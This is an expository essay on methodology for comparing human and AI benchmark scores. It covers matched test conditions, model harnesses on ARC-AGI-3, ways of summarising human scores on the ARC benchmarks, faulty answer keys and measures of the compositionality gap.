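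Researchers disagree about whether to use probabilities when comparing models with people. Dentella and colleagues asked versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical and found low accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities the models gave the same sentences and found near-perfect scores on most types, except for nested clauses, where people were also near chance. Dentella, Leivada and colleagues object that nobody can measure such probabilities in a person. This is a good reason to have people choose between two sentences as well, as BLiMP, a test of English grammar, did. An individual person scored an estimated 88.6 percent on it, compared with 81.5 percent for GPT-2.

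The models that Hu and Frank tested are also much less capable than current ones. If the trend they found has continued, the form of the answer should matter less today, but other conditions can still change a score greatly.

### Matching the conditions one by one

Instructions should give people and models the same information, even if the wording differs. If people read that an answer must be a whole number, the model's prompt should include that too. An exact match is impossible when people learn the task from an animation and the model accepts only text.

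Researchers can easily give people and models the same worked examples, but the examples may help them in different ways. A person may need an example to understand the task, while a model may need it mainly to learn the expected format. Testing both groups with and without examples shows how much each depends on them. No set of examples can remove the difference between a person's lifetime of experience and a model's training data.

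If people improve with practice during a session, researchers can give the model similar practice by keeping the earlier questions and its answers in the prompt. If the model starts each question afresh, they should compare its answers with people's answers to the first question they see. Practice over several days has no clear equivalent for a model. Retraining the model is the closest, but nobody knows how much retraining equals an hour of practice.

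Either both people and models should get feedback, or neither should. If a person learns after each question whether the answer was right, the model's prompt should also say whether each of its earlier answers was right. A message such as "wrong" is easy to give to both, but an instructor's tone or facial expression is hard to reproduce for a model.

The number of attempts can change a score even if ability stays the same. Suppose a test-taker has a 70 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt.

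| Rule for counting a question as solved | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 0.7 | 70% |
| Correct at least once in three attempts | 1 − 0.3³ | 97% |
| Correct on all four attempts | 0.7⁴ | 24% |

H-ARC allowed people three attempts, while Kelly and colleagues required models to be right four times out of four. Using the same rule for both isn't enough to make the tests match, because people's repeated attempts are rarely independent. A person trying again remembers the first answer and knows it was wrong, so the model needs that information too. Requiring four correct answers is hard to apply to people, because someone who has solved a question once can repeat the answer.

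A time limit for people has no exact equivalent for a model, which instead gets a budget of tokens, the pieces of text it processes and writes. If the budget is too small, a model can fail at a task it is able to do. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that had to fill a gap in a sentence about putting glow sticks in jars, where the writer needed larger jars because something was too big. With few internal processing steps the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Researchers can increase the token budget until the model's score stops rising, and give people enough time for their scores to level off too. If they also want to measure speed, they can report accuracy at several time limits and token budgets.

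Tools are simpler to match. If the model is allowed to run code, people should have a computer and know how to program, or the model should be tested without code. Otherwise, the test compares a person without a computer to a model with one. If most of the people can't program, there is no good match, because teaching them would change the population being tested.

A model usually has access to the whole question while it answers, so people should be able to reread it and perhaps take notes. Lappin connects models' success with nested sentences to their almost perfect access to earlier text, and human memory is far more limited. That difference is part of the result if the test is meant to measure memory, but otherwise it is an auxiliary demand on people, a difficulty separate from the ability being tested.

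Puzzles that use images are the hardest to put into equivalent text. In a grid of coloured squares, a person can see at a glance that two shapes are mirror images. A model that receives the grid as rows of digits has to work out which squares lie above one another. Researchers can make the test the same by giving the model the picture or giving people the digits. If the model can't process images, they have to use the digits, which would make the puzzles much harder for most people. Questions written entirely in words, such as the one about the garage tools, avoid the problem.

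### GPT-6 Astra with and without its memory

A model's harness is the software around it during a test, which controls what input the model receives, what information it keeps and which tools it can use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model plus its harness. A test of an agent therefore tests both, and changing the harness can change the score as much as changing the model.

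ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. The benchmark measures how efficiently they do so, using the number of actions people needed as the baseline. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

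The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using them. ARC Prize tested both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: own notes only | Provider Adapter: reasoning preserved |
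|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline score of 62.7 percent was measured at maximum effort, and the 99.9 percent at high effort. With effort held equal, the harnesses differed by 35.9 points at maximum and 45.1 points at high. When the model had to rely on its notes, more effort helped much more than it did with the Provider Adapter, where it made little difference. Even with notes, though, the lowest effort setting did worse than none.

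The Provider Adapter raised the score by 61.5 points even with effort set to none. That setting presumably left little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping the earlier conversation.

The Standard harness measures how well a model can play when it keeps only what it chooses to write down. ARC Prize uses this harness because it treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should be able to succeed under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well the model plays with the memory features its developer built for it.

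A person's situation is much closer to that of a model using the Provider Adapter, because people playing the games remember their last move and why they made it. To put people in the position of a model using the Standard harness, researchers would have to replace the player before every move with a stranger who could read only the previous players' notes. A group playing this way would probably do much worse than one person playing alone.

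The test conditions still differed for people and models. ARC Prize gave its human participants no scratch pad, while the Provider Adapter may preserve details that a person would forget. Participants attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game, and the model had no comparable deadline. In another test, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built a maze solver for one game. ARC Prize warns against comparing that result directly with people, who had no such tools.

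With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels. This supports the claim that Astra learns these games at least as efficiently as a typical person when both can remember what they have done. The 62.7 percent result is weak evidence for or against that claim, because the people behind the baseline could always remember their earlier play.

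## Turning many people's answers into one human score

When ten people take a test, a benchmark usually reports one human score. Researchers can average the ten scores, take the highest, grade the most common answer to each question, or count the questions that at least one person solved. These methods can give results more than 50 points apart on the same set of answers.

### What each summary measures

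Suppose five people, A to E, each answer the same five questions.

| Question | People who solved it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, B |
| 4 | C, D |
| 5 | E |

The people tested gave 14 correct answers out of a possible 25, so their average score was 56 percent. But the human score could be anything from 40 to 100 percent, depending on how their answers are summarized.

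| Summary | Human score | What it tells the reader | Comparable figure for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 56% | How a typical member of the group does | Average accuracy on one attempt |
| Best person | 60% | How well the strongest member does | Best of several complete runs |
| Majority vote | 40% | What more than half of the group gets right | Answer given by most of several samples |
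| At least two solvers | 80% | Which questions people can solve, with some protection against luck | Questions solved in at least two of several samples |
| At least one solver | 100% | Which questions anyone in the group can solve | Questions solved in at least one of several samples |

Some tests also measure how quickly people finish or how many moves they need, and researchers often report the median among those who finished. The comparable figure for a model is the median over its successful runs, and it should come with the share of runs that failed.

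Majority voting amplifies people's tendency to answer a question correctly or incorrectly. If five people each have a 70 percent chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority is right 32 percent of the time. Most of the SuperGLUE baselines that Declerck and colleagues examined came from votes, so they measure how small groups performed. A single person would probably have scored lower on the easier questions.

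The number of questions that at least one person solves depends heavily on how many people try each one. If 30 percent of people can solve a puzzle, a random group of two will include a solver 51 percent of the time, and a group of ten 97 percent of the time. A human score based on this count therefore means little without the group size.

Ten samples from one model are also a poor match for ten people. People bring different knowledge and habits to a puzzle, so one may solve it when another cannot. A model that gets a puzzle wrong may well make the same mistake on the next try. Ten different models would be a closer match, although models trained on similar data may share mistakes too.

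### H-ARC: 64.2 percent or 98.8 percent

LeGris and colleagues' H-ARC study, which gave each Mechanical Turk worker a few random ARC puzzles, reported two of these summaries side by side and broke them down by number of attempts. These are the results for the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set.

| Attempts allowed | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
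| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Two more attempts raised the average by 16.4 points but the other column by only 3, since it was already near its maximum. After each attempt, participants learned whether they were right, and for most of the study the software stopped them from submitting the same wrong grid twice. The improvement therefore includes some learning from feedback.

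The 98.8 percent figure for the evaluation set means that for 395 of the 400 puzzles, at least one of the roughly ten people who tried the puzzle solved it. Nobody achieved that score individually. The other five puzzles may still be solvable. If one person in ten can solve a puzzle, ten random people will all fail 35 percent of the time, and LeGris and colleagues make the same point about their unsolved puzzles. So 98.8 percent probably understates the share of puzzles that people can solve, though it is far higher than a typical person's score.

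Individual scores also varied widely around the average. Of the participants, 33.8 percent solved every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7 percent solved none. If everyone had the same 64.2 percent chance of solving each of five puzzles, only about 11 percent would have solved all five and fewer than 1 percent would have solved none. People who left early tried fewer puzzles, which makes both extremes more common, but probably not by this much. Some participants were much better at the puzzles than others, or tried much harder.

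The choice of summary changes how far ahead of the models people appear to be. In 2024, one of the best systems on the public leaderboard, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, solved 42.0 percent of the evaluation set. That was 18 points below the average worker's 60.2 percent and 56 points below the whole group of workers. The system wrote about 8,000 candidate programs and chose its submissions by a vote among them, so it wasn't one model answering once. But a person also discards ideas before submitting a grid, and both had two submissions. The average is therefore the better comparison for a claim about a typical worker.

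LeGris and colleagues argue that the averages, which depend on pay and other conditions, may be less durable than the finding that people can solve nearly all the puzzles. They are right, but the averages are still more useful for deciding whether to give a task to a person or a model. That decision depends on how often each succeeds, and knowing that at least one person in a group of ten would get the task right is little help.

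*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the original ARC's 100 private puzzles. Each is one person's score on the whole test, unlike H-ARC's similar figure of 98.8 percent. The two scores show what a capable person can do, not what is typical, because there were only two people and nothing indicates they were chosen at random.

### The 100 percent on ARC-AGI-2

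ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles in the same format. In its technical report, Chollet and colleagues describe testing candidate puzzles on 407 people, who worked alone at computers in a conference room. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved it within their first two attempts.

The human score of 100 percent follows from the rule for choosing puzzles. If ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, drops every puzzle that fewer than two people solved, every remaining puzzle has at least two solvers, so the score would be 100 percent whether the average person solved 30 percent or 90 percent of them.

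Several other human figures are in circulation, and each counts something different.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Final puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on each final puzzle, averaged over puzzles |
| 66% | Success rate over all attempts on the final puzzles |
| 62% | Success rate over all attempts, including puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped |
| 60% | Average of the "human panel" when the benchmark launched |
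| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the semi-private evaluation set |

The 60 percent figure appeared in eWeek's coverage of the launch. The 62 percent figure comes from 8,277 successes in 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids. Most puzzles have one test grid, but about a third of the candidates had two or more. For the first filter, a tester who solved one grid counted as a solver, although according to the technical report, two testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets.

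The 75 and 66 percent figures can both be right because people did not attempt every puzzle equally often. Suppose two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it. The success rates are 100 and 50 percent, so the average over puzzles is 75 percent, but the success rate over all attempts is 7 out of 12, or 58 percent.

The two-solver rule helps create this difference. A puzzle that only two people tried could be kept only if both solved it, so its success rate had to be 100 percent, while a puzzle that ten people tried could be kept with a rate of 20 percent. Between two and ten people attempted each final puzzle, and averaging over puzzles gives a rate based on two people as much weight as one based on ten.

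The wording has also changed between versions of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The May 2025 version reports that the average test-taker solved 66 percent of the puzzles they attempted, while the January 2026 revision reports that people solved 66 percent of attempted test grids. The first figure is an average over people and the second an average over attempts, so they would be equal only by coincidence or if everyone made the same number of attempts.

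None of these averages is specific to the 120 puzzles of the semi-private set, on which ARC Prize tests commercial models. The outside estimate for this set uses the technical report's chart, which shows that about 4.8 people solved the average puzzle, and the launch announcement, which says that nine or ten people attempted each one. Dividing solvers by attempters gives 53 percent for nine people and 48 percent for ten.

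The weak point in this estimate is the number of people who attempted each puzzle. If an average of seven people attempted each semi-private puzzle, which fits the report's range of two to ten, the success rate would be 69 percent. But there is good reason to expect a figure below 66 percent, because Chollet and colleagues placed puzzles that most people solved easily in the public training set. An average that includes those puzzles should be higher than one for the evaluation sets.

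ARC Prize's human data can narrow the range. ARC Prize (2025) promised in its launch post to release results for the public puzzles, and it has since put human testing data online. The public evaluation set also has 120 puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues balanced the evaluation sets so that mean human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, so the average on the public set should be almost the same as on the semi-private one. Until someone reports that average with a clear rule for counting attempts, a human average between one half and two thirds seems most plausible.

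Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked for ten seconds and moved on had failed it. The $5 bonus rewarded this kind of skipping. The average would be higher among people who seriously tried, but how much higher depends on what counts as trying.

The two-solver rule also lets some very hard puzzles through. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, a group of ten will include at least two solvers 26 percent of the time. If one in five can solve it, the chance is 62 percent. Having two solvers is therefore weak evidence that a puzzle is easy for people, although it is good evidence that they can find the answer.

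A model that scores 85 percent on the semi-private set would therefore be well above the average participant and 15 points below the listed human score. No single person earned the human score. The average participant attempted only about 33 test grids, drawn from all the candidate puzzles, so few people, if any, could have tried all 120 puzzles in the set.

### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize released much more detail for ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person could play each game only once and had never seen it before, so the results measure learning from scratch.

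ARC Prize again kept only games that at least two people had completed, and sent the others back to their developers or dropped them. It then published every play of the 25 public games. Players completed every level in 145 of the 342 plays (42 percent), although at least two people had finished each game.

Averaging the completion rates in the same table over games gives 45 percent. This is higher than 42 percent because one game had 54 plays, many more than any other, and only 15 of them succeeded. Only six of the 25 games were completed by more than half of their players, so counting the games solved by a majority would give a human score of 24 percent.

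These rates are strict because a player who misses only the last level counts as a failure. In one nine-level game, two of 14 players finished, but at least ten of the 14 completed six or more levels. In a six-level game, all ten players finished.

The rates also depend on how half-hearted players are counted. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize counted a play as an attempt only if it included more than 30 actions. It also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games, often abandoning hard ones to try more of the easy ones. Many of these plays would have counted as failures under ARC-AGI-2's five-second rule. Completion rates may be lower than 42 percent for the private games used for official scores, because ARC Prize deliberately made them harder.

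### Scoring efficiency

Models' official scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions they take as well as how many levels they complete. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the model used, the score for that level is

*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²).

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that completes it in 10 scores 100 percent, one that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. A model that does not complete the level scores zero. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from outweighing poor play on the others.

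Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. If a model matches the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and fails the last, its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), or 66.7 percent. The score for a game cannot exceed 100 percent, and the benchmark score is the average over games.

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level. *ARC-AGI-3* defended this choice as a way to exclude the top player as an outlier while still comparing models with a strong human. On April 14, 2026, the median player replaced the second-best and the cap rose from 1 to 1.15, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the shortest solution out of reach, so the second-best player's count partly reflected luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every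 level but one still scored below 100 percent.

"Median player" here means the median among people who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't affect the baseline. If an even number completed it, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. With four finishers, for example, the third-fastest sets the baseline.

Suppose ten people reach a level. Six complete it, in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and four give up. A model completes it in 55 actions.

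| Rule for the baseline | Baseline | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best player | 25 actions | 21% |
| Median of the six who finished | 40 actions | 53% |
| Median of all ten, with the four who gave up ranked last | 60 actions | 115% |

The model did better than five of the ten people, but under the current rule it gets about half marks. If the ten people were scored the same way as the model, with zero for those who gave up, they would average 55 percent. The human baseline counts as 100 percent only because it leaves out the four failures.

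This selection gets stronger as a game goes on. Players have to complete each level to reach the next, so only people who passed all the earlier levels set the baseline for the last one, which also has the greatest weight. In 15 of the 25 public games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the true median player did not complete the game.

Leaving out people who give up avoids guessing how many actions they would have needed. Someone who stops after 200 actions might have needed 210 or 2,000. Successful players are also a reasonable baseline for a benchmark meant to show when AI learns as efficiently as people who can do the task. With this baseline, a score of 100 percent means that a model is about as efficient as a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than a typical player.

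GPT-6 Astra's efficiency with its memory preserved is therefore more impressive than it would be against a baseline of everyone who tried. A low score is harder to interpret. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum critique of the benchmark, momom2 objects that ARC Prize defined the human score as 100 percent without calculating what people would average. Using the report's graphs and help from an AI model, momom2 estimates an average between 40 and 80 percent. This is a rough guess, but the objection is sound. At launch, ARC Prize compared people who could solve "100%" of the games with models that scored below 1 percent, although the first figure is the share of games that at least two people solved and the second is an efficiency score.

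The mismatch did not create the gap, since the best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent, far below any plausible human average. The choice of baseline matters much more once models complete most levels, because changing it can then move a model from "below human" to "above human" with no change in its play.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these summaries except the action counts depend on an answer key. In an ARC puzzle, an error in the key is fairly easy to spot because the rule has to fit the examples. Answers to questions about jokes, motives or manners are harder to check.

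For *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), Ying, Collins and colleagues took 30 items from each of ten benchmarks of social and common-sense reasoning and had 240 people on Prolific rate them again. Each person rated the 30 items from one benchmark on a slider from 1 to 100 instead of picking an answer. Ying and colleagues then converted each slider position into one of the original options.

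On average, 63.5 percent of people agreed with the answer key on an item. Fewer than half agreed with it on 80 of the 300 items (26.7 percent). Agreement varied greatly between benchmarks.

| Task | Agreement with the key | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 90.3% | 43.9% |
| Beliefs and actions of a character | 78.5% | 50% |
| Identifying irony | 68.0% | 50% |
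| Whether one film character spoke two lines | 58.4% | 50% |
| Ambiguous social stories | 39.9% | 25% |
| Whether a remark is supportive | 32.1% | 33.3% |

Low agreement does not always mean that the key is wrong. One of the remarks was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." Most people found it more supportive than unsupportive, but the keyed answer is "unsupportive". Without the surrounding conversation, their reading is at least as good as the keyed one. Another item has more than one good answer. Jan searches the house because she is scared that a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The keyed answer is that she was afraid of criminals, but most people also thought it very likely that she wanted to be safe.

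In a third item, monkeys tear a fisherman's net while he is away, so he still believes it is in good condition. The key's answer, that he will go fishing with it, is correct, but participants split between that and buying repair equipment. Those who chose the equipment had probably lost track of what the fisherman knew, and a human baseline should count their answers as errors.

The slider may have added some disagreement. For the remarks, positions from 34 to 66 counted as neutral, so someone who found a remark mildly supportive and stopped at 60 was counted as calling it neutral. A later version of the study covers nine of the benchmarks and reports higher agreement on seven of them, including 45 percent for the remarks and 53 percent for the ambiguous stories, though the 53 percent comes from only 120 answers. People in that version also rated their confidence, and many who disagreed with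 one another were confident, so guessing doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

Comparing how often people agree with the answer key and with one another can help locate the problem. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) did this for short scenarios about emotions, using labels derived from psychological theory. People usually agreed with one another at least as much as with the labels. If nearly everyone picks the same answer and the key has a different one, the key is worth rechecking. It may still be right, since most people can fall for a trick question like the one about the price of the coat. If people disagree with both the key and one another, the question is probably ambiguous or hard.

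A faulty key lowers the score of people who answer well. Let *e* be the share of two-option questions with the wrong answer in the key, and *p* the chance that a person finds the truly correct answer. The person's measured accuracy is

(1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*).

When *p* is 95 percent and *e* is 10 percent, the person's score is 86 percent. The person is marked wrong on almost every faulty question and gets credit for one only by making a mistake.

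A model can avoid this loss if it has learned the labelling habits of the benchmark's writers. If it is right on 90 percent of the sound questions and gives the keyed answer on 80 percent of the faulty ones, it scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 80, or 89 percent. It appears to beat the person by 3 points, although it is 5 points worse on the questions with a correct key. A model trained on the benchmark's answers could gain the same advantage.

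Faulty keys affect the other summaries differently. A majority vote removes people's individual slips, so five people who are each right 95 percent of the time will together be marked wrong on nearly every question with a faulty key. Counting the questions that at least one person solved can hide the fault. If ten such people answer a two-option question with a wrong key, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them slips and gives the keyed answer, so the question counts as solvable. The chance that two or more do so is only 9 percent, which is a good argument for ARC Prize's two-solver rule on tests where guessing is easy.

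To find faulty questions, researchers can show reviewers the keyed answer with the reasoning behind it and ask whether it holds up, as *AGORA* did. They can then remove the questions that fail the review for both people and models, and keep those that people simply got wrong. This is better than dropping every question on which fewer than half of the people agree with the key. That rule would remove many faulty questions, but it would also remove sound ones that most people get wrong, such as the one about the fisherman's net, and so raise the human score by discarding real mistakes.

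## Measuring what is lost between separate steps and the whole task

A solver who can do two steps separately may still fail a question that requires both. Researchers call the size of this loss the compositionality gap, but they calculate it in three ways, which can give quite different numbers for the same set of answers.

### Three measures with one name

Suppose a model takes 100 items, each with two sub-questions and a composed question. It gets both sub-questions right on 80 items and the composed question right on 60, including 55 of those 80.

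| | Composed question right | Composed question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sub-questions right | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| At least one sub-question wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Press and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "compositionality gap" in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They calculated how often the model failed the composed question when it had answered both sub-questions correctly. Here that is 25 out of 80, or 31 percent, which we can call the conditional gap. Dividing the same 25 failures by all 100 items gives a joint gap of 25 percent. The simplest method is to subtract composed accuracy from the both-correct rate, which gives 80 − 60, or 20 percentage points. Alazraki and colleagues used this plain difference for AgentCoMa, and it is what "compositionality gap" on its own means from here on.

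Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) use the term in two ways within one paper, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* The text defines the gap as a share of all items (the joint gap), but the chart comparing models shows it as a share of the items with every step right (the conditional gap). If a model solves both steps on half of the items and then fails the composed question on half of those, the joint gap is 25 percent and the conditional gap is 50 percent.

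The plain difference is smaller than the joint gap whenever the model gets some composed questions right despite missing a sub-question. Let *B* be the both-correct rate, *C* the composed accuracy, and *J* the share of items with all three questions right. The joint gap is *B* − *J*, and the plain difference is

*B* − *C* = (*B* − *J*) − (*C* − *J*).

The last term is the share of items where the model succeeded on the whole task despite missing a sub-question. In the example it is 5 percent, so these five successes offset five of the 25 failures among the 80 items where the model answered every sub-question correctly. If a reader knows only that *B* is 80 percent and *C* is 60 percent, *J* could be anything from 40 to 60 percent, and the joint gap anything from 20 to 40 percent.

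This cancelling may matter on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions. Alazraki and colleagues ran 16 models on it and found an average both-correct rate of 53 percent and an average composed accuracy of 52 percent, a gap they call negligible. They also report that in over 80 percent of the failures on composed questions, the model had missed at least one sub-question, so it had solved both in up to 20 percent. Since the models failed 48 percent of the composed questions, such failures could make up nearly 10 percent of all items, offset by almost as many correct composed answers where the model had missed a sub-question. This is a rough upper limit because it combines averages over different models, but the one-point gap doesn't mean that models always combine the steps successfully.

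The plain difference becomes negative if there are enough successes outside the both-correct group. This happened for a minority of the models on Bamboogle and for the people who took AgentCoMa, who did 3.9 points better on the composed questions than on both steps separately. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues describe two ways a model can get a composed question right without combining the steps. One of their questions asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer correctly without knowing when she was born, either because her name often appeared near "United States" in its training data or because it guessed a common answer. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training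 data.

One important advantage of the plain difference is that random slips don't inflate it. Suppose a solver has a 90 percent chance of doing any step correctly, alone or within a composed question, and slips are independent. The both-correct rate and the composed accuracy are then both 81 percent, so the plain difference is zero, as it should be for a solver who loses nothing by combining steps. But the solver will still slip on 19 percent of the composed questions whose steps it got right separately, so the conditional gap is 19 percent and the joint gap is about 15 percent.

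Researchers can avoid choosing between these weaknesses by publishing all four counts, as in the table above. The counts are easier to collect from a model, which can answer all three questions in an item without remembering the others, than from people, because answering the sub-questions shows a person how to solve the composed one.

### What step accuracy alone predicts

Longer tasks give a solver more chances to make a mistake. If the solver gets each step right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *t* steps is *p<sup>t</sup>*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

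*H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*).

| Accuracy on each step | Success on 2 steps | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 35% | Under 0.1% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 90% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

If people get 99 percent of single steps right and a model gets 95 percent, they will be only four points apart on a benchmark of single steps. On ten-step tasks, people would succeed 90 percent of the time and the model 60 percent. The model would trail by 30 points even if it had no special trouble combining steps.

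On two-step questions, the same accuracies predict 98 percent for people and 90 percent for the model, so compounding errors alone can't produce a 30-point difference. The compositionality gap already accounts for compounding, because a solver who makes more mistakes on single steps gets both steps right on fewer questions. For a ten-step task, the equivalent starting point would be the share of items on which the solver gets all ten steps right separately.

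Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from the formula. Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long, even though the improvement looks trivial on a test of single steps.

### When errors are not independent

Mistakes often cluster, because an item that is confusing at one step may be confusing at the next. If a solver scores 90 percent on each of two steps, the share of items with both steps correct is 81 percent if errors are independent, 80 percent if they never fall on the same item, and 90 percent if they always do. On Bamboogle, the models averaged 69 percent on each step. Multiplying these averages gives 48 percent, but the models got both steps right on 53 percent of items. Some of that difference may come from averaging over strong and weak models, which also raises the observed rate above the product.

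How mistakes cluster matters more on long tasks. Suppose a solver gets every step right on half of the ten-step tasks and 90 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is still 95 percent, but it completes 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 60 percent if the mistakes were spread evenly across tasks. If all the mistakes fell on 5 percent of the tasks, it would complete 95 percent.

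Step accuracy can also fall as a task goes on, so a model may complete the whole task less often than multiplying its initial step accuracies would predict. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. The model always had the plan and the facts it needed, and all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn would take 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

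Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and found that the more errors a model saw, the less accurate it was on turn 100. Earlier errors can't explain a model's first mistake, so they don't change its chance of a perfect run, but they lower average accuracy on later steps and may make it harder to recover. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on the first turn, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy.

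Self-correction can raise success on the whole task above what first-attempt accuracy on single steps would predict. A solver who gets 95 percent of steps right at first, but notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, ends up with 99 percent of steps right, because 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.99. Success on ten steps rises from 60 to 90 percent, provided that the solver doesn't also change correct answers to wrong ones. A test of single steps won't measure this ability if mistakes only become noticeable later, for example when a total comes out absurdly large.

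Models that reasoned at length before answering did much better on Sinha and colleagues' task, and their earlier mistakes no longer made new ones more likely. When a single turn contained many additions, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do more than 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. How a model compared with people on this task would therefore depend heavily on whether it could write out its work.

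### Press and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3

Press and colleagues ran the original experiments on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters. They asked two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and also asked each step as a separate question. Larger models answered more of the single-step questions correctly, but the conditional gap stayed at roughly 40 percent across model sizes. The gap narrowed when a model wrote out the sub-questions and answered them one at a time.

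Larger models can answer more composed questions even when the conditional gap stays constant. Suppose a small model answers both single-fact questions correctly for 20 out of 100 items and the composed question for 12 of those 20, while a large model does so for 80 items and 48 of those 80. The conditional gap is 40 percent for each, although the large model answers four times as many composed questions. The large model's 80 items probably also include more obscure facts, so the two percentages describe different sets of questions. The GPT-3 result does show that larger models recalled more facts but were no more reliable at combining the ones they recalled.

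Results from newer models weaken the claim that size makes no difference. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested several model families on four tasks with 100 examples each: finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The conditional gap fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39 percent in the largest, and from 74 to 49 percent for OLMo 2. The improvement slowed as the models grew, with none between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models. These figures do not directly update the 40 percent found by Press and colleagues, because only two of the four tasks combine facts as their questions did, and the prompts were bare inputs and outputs instead of full questions.

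### Two-step factual questions answered at once

When a model has to answer immediately, it must find the intermediate fact and use it without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning. Small models are still bad at it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of facts, such as the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models got 19 or 20 of the 20 questions right for each step, but only 11 or 12 of the composed questions. They typically gave the intermediate fact as their answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, got every separate step and 12 composed questions right, so all three measures give 40 percent. But the test had only 20 chains, and rewording the composed questions raised the model's score to 14.

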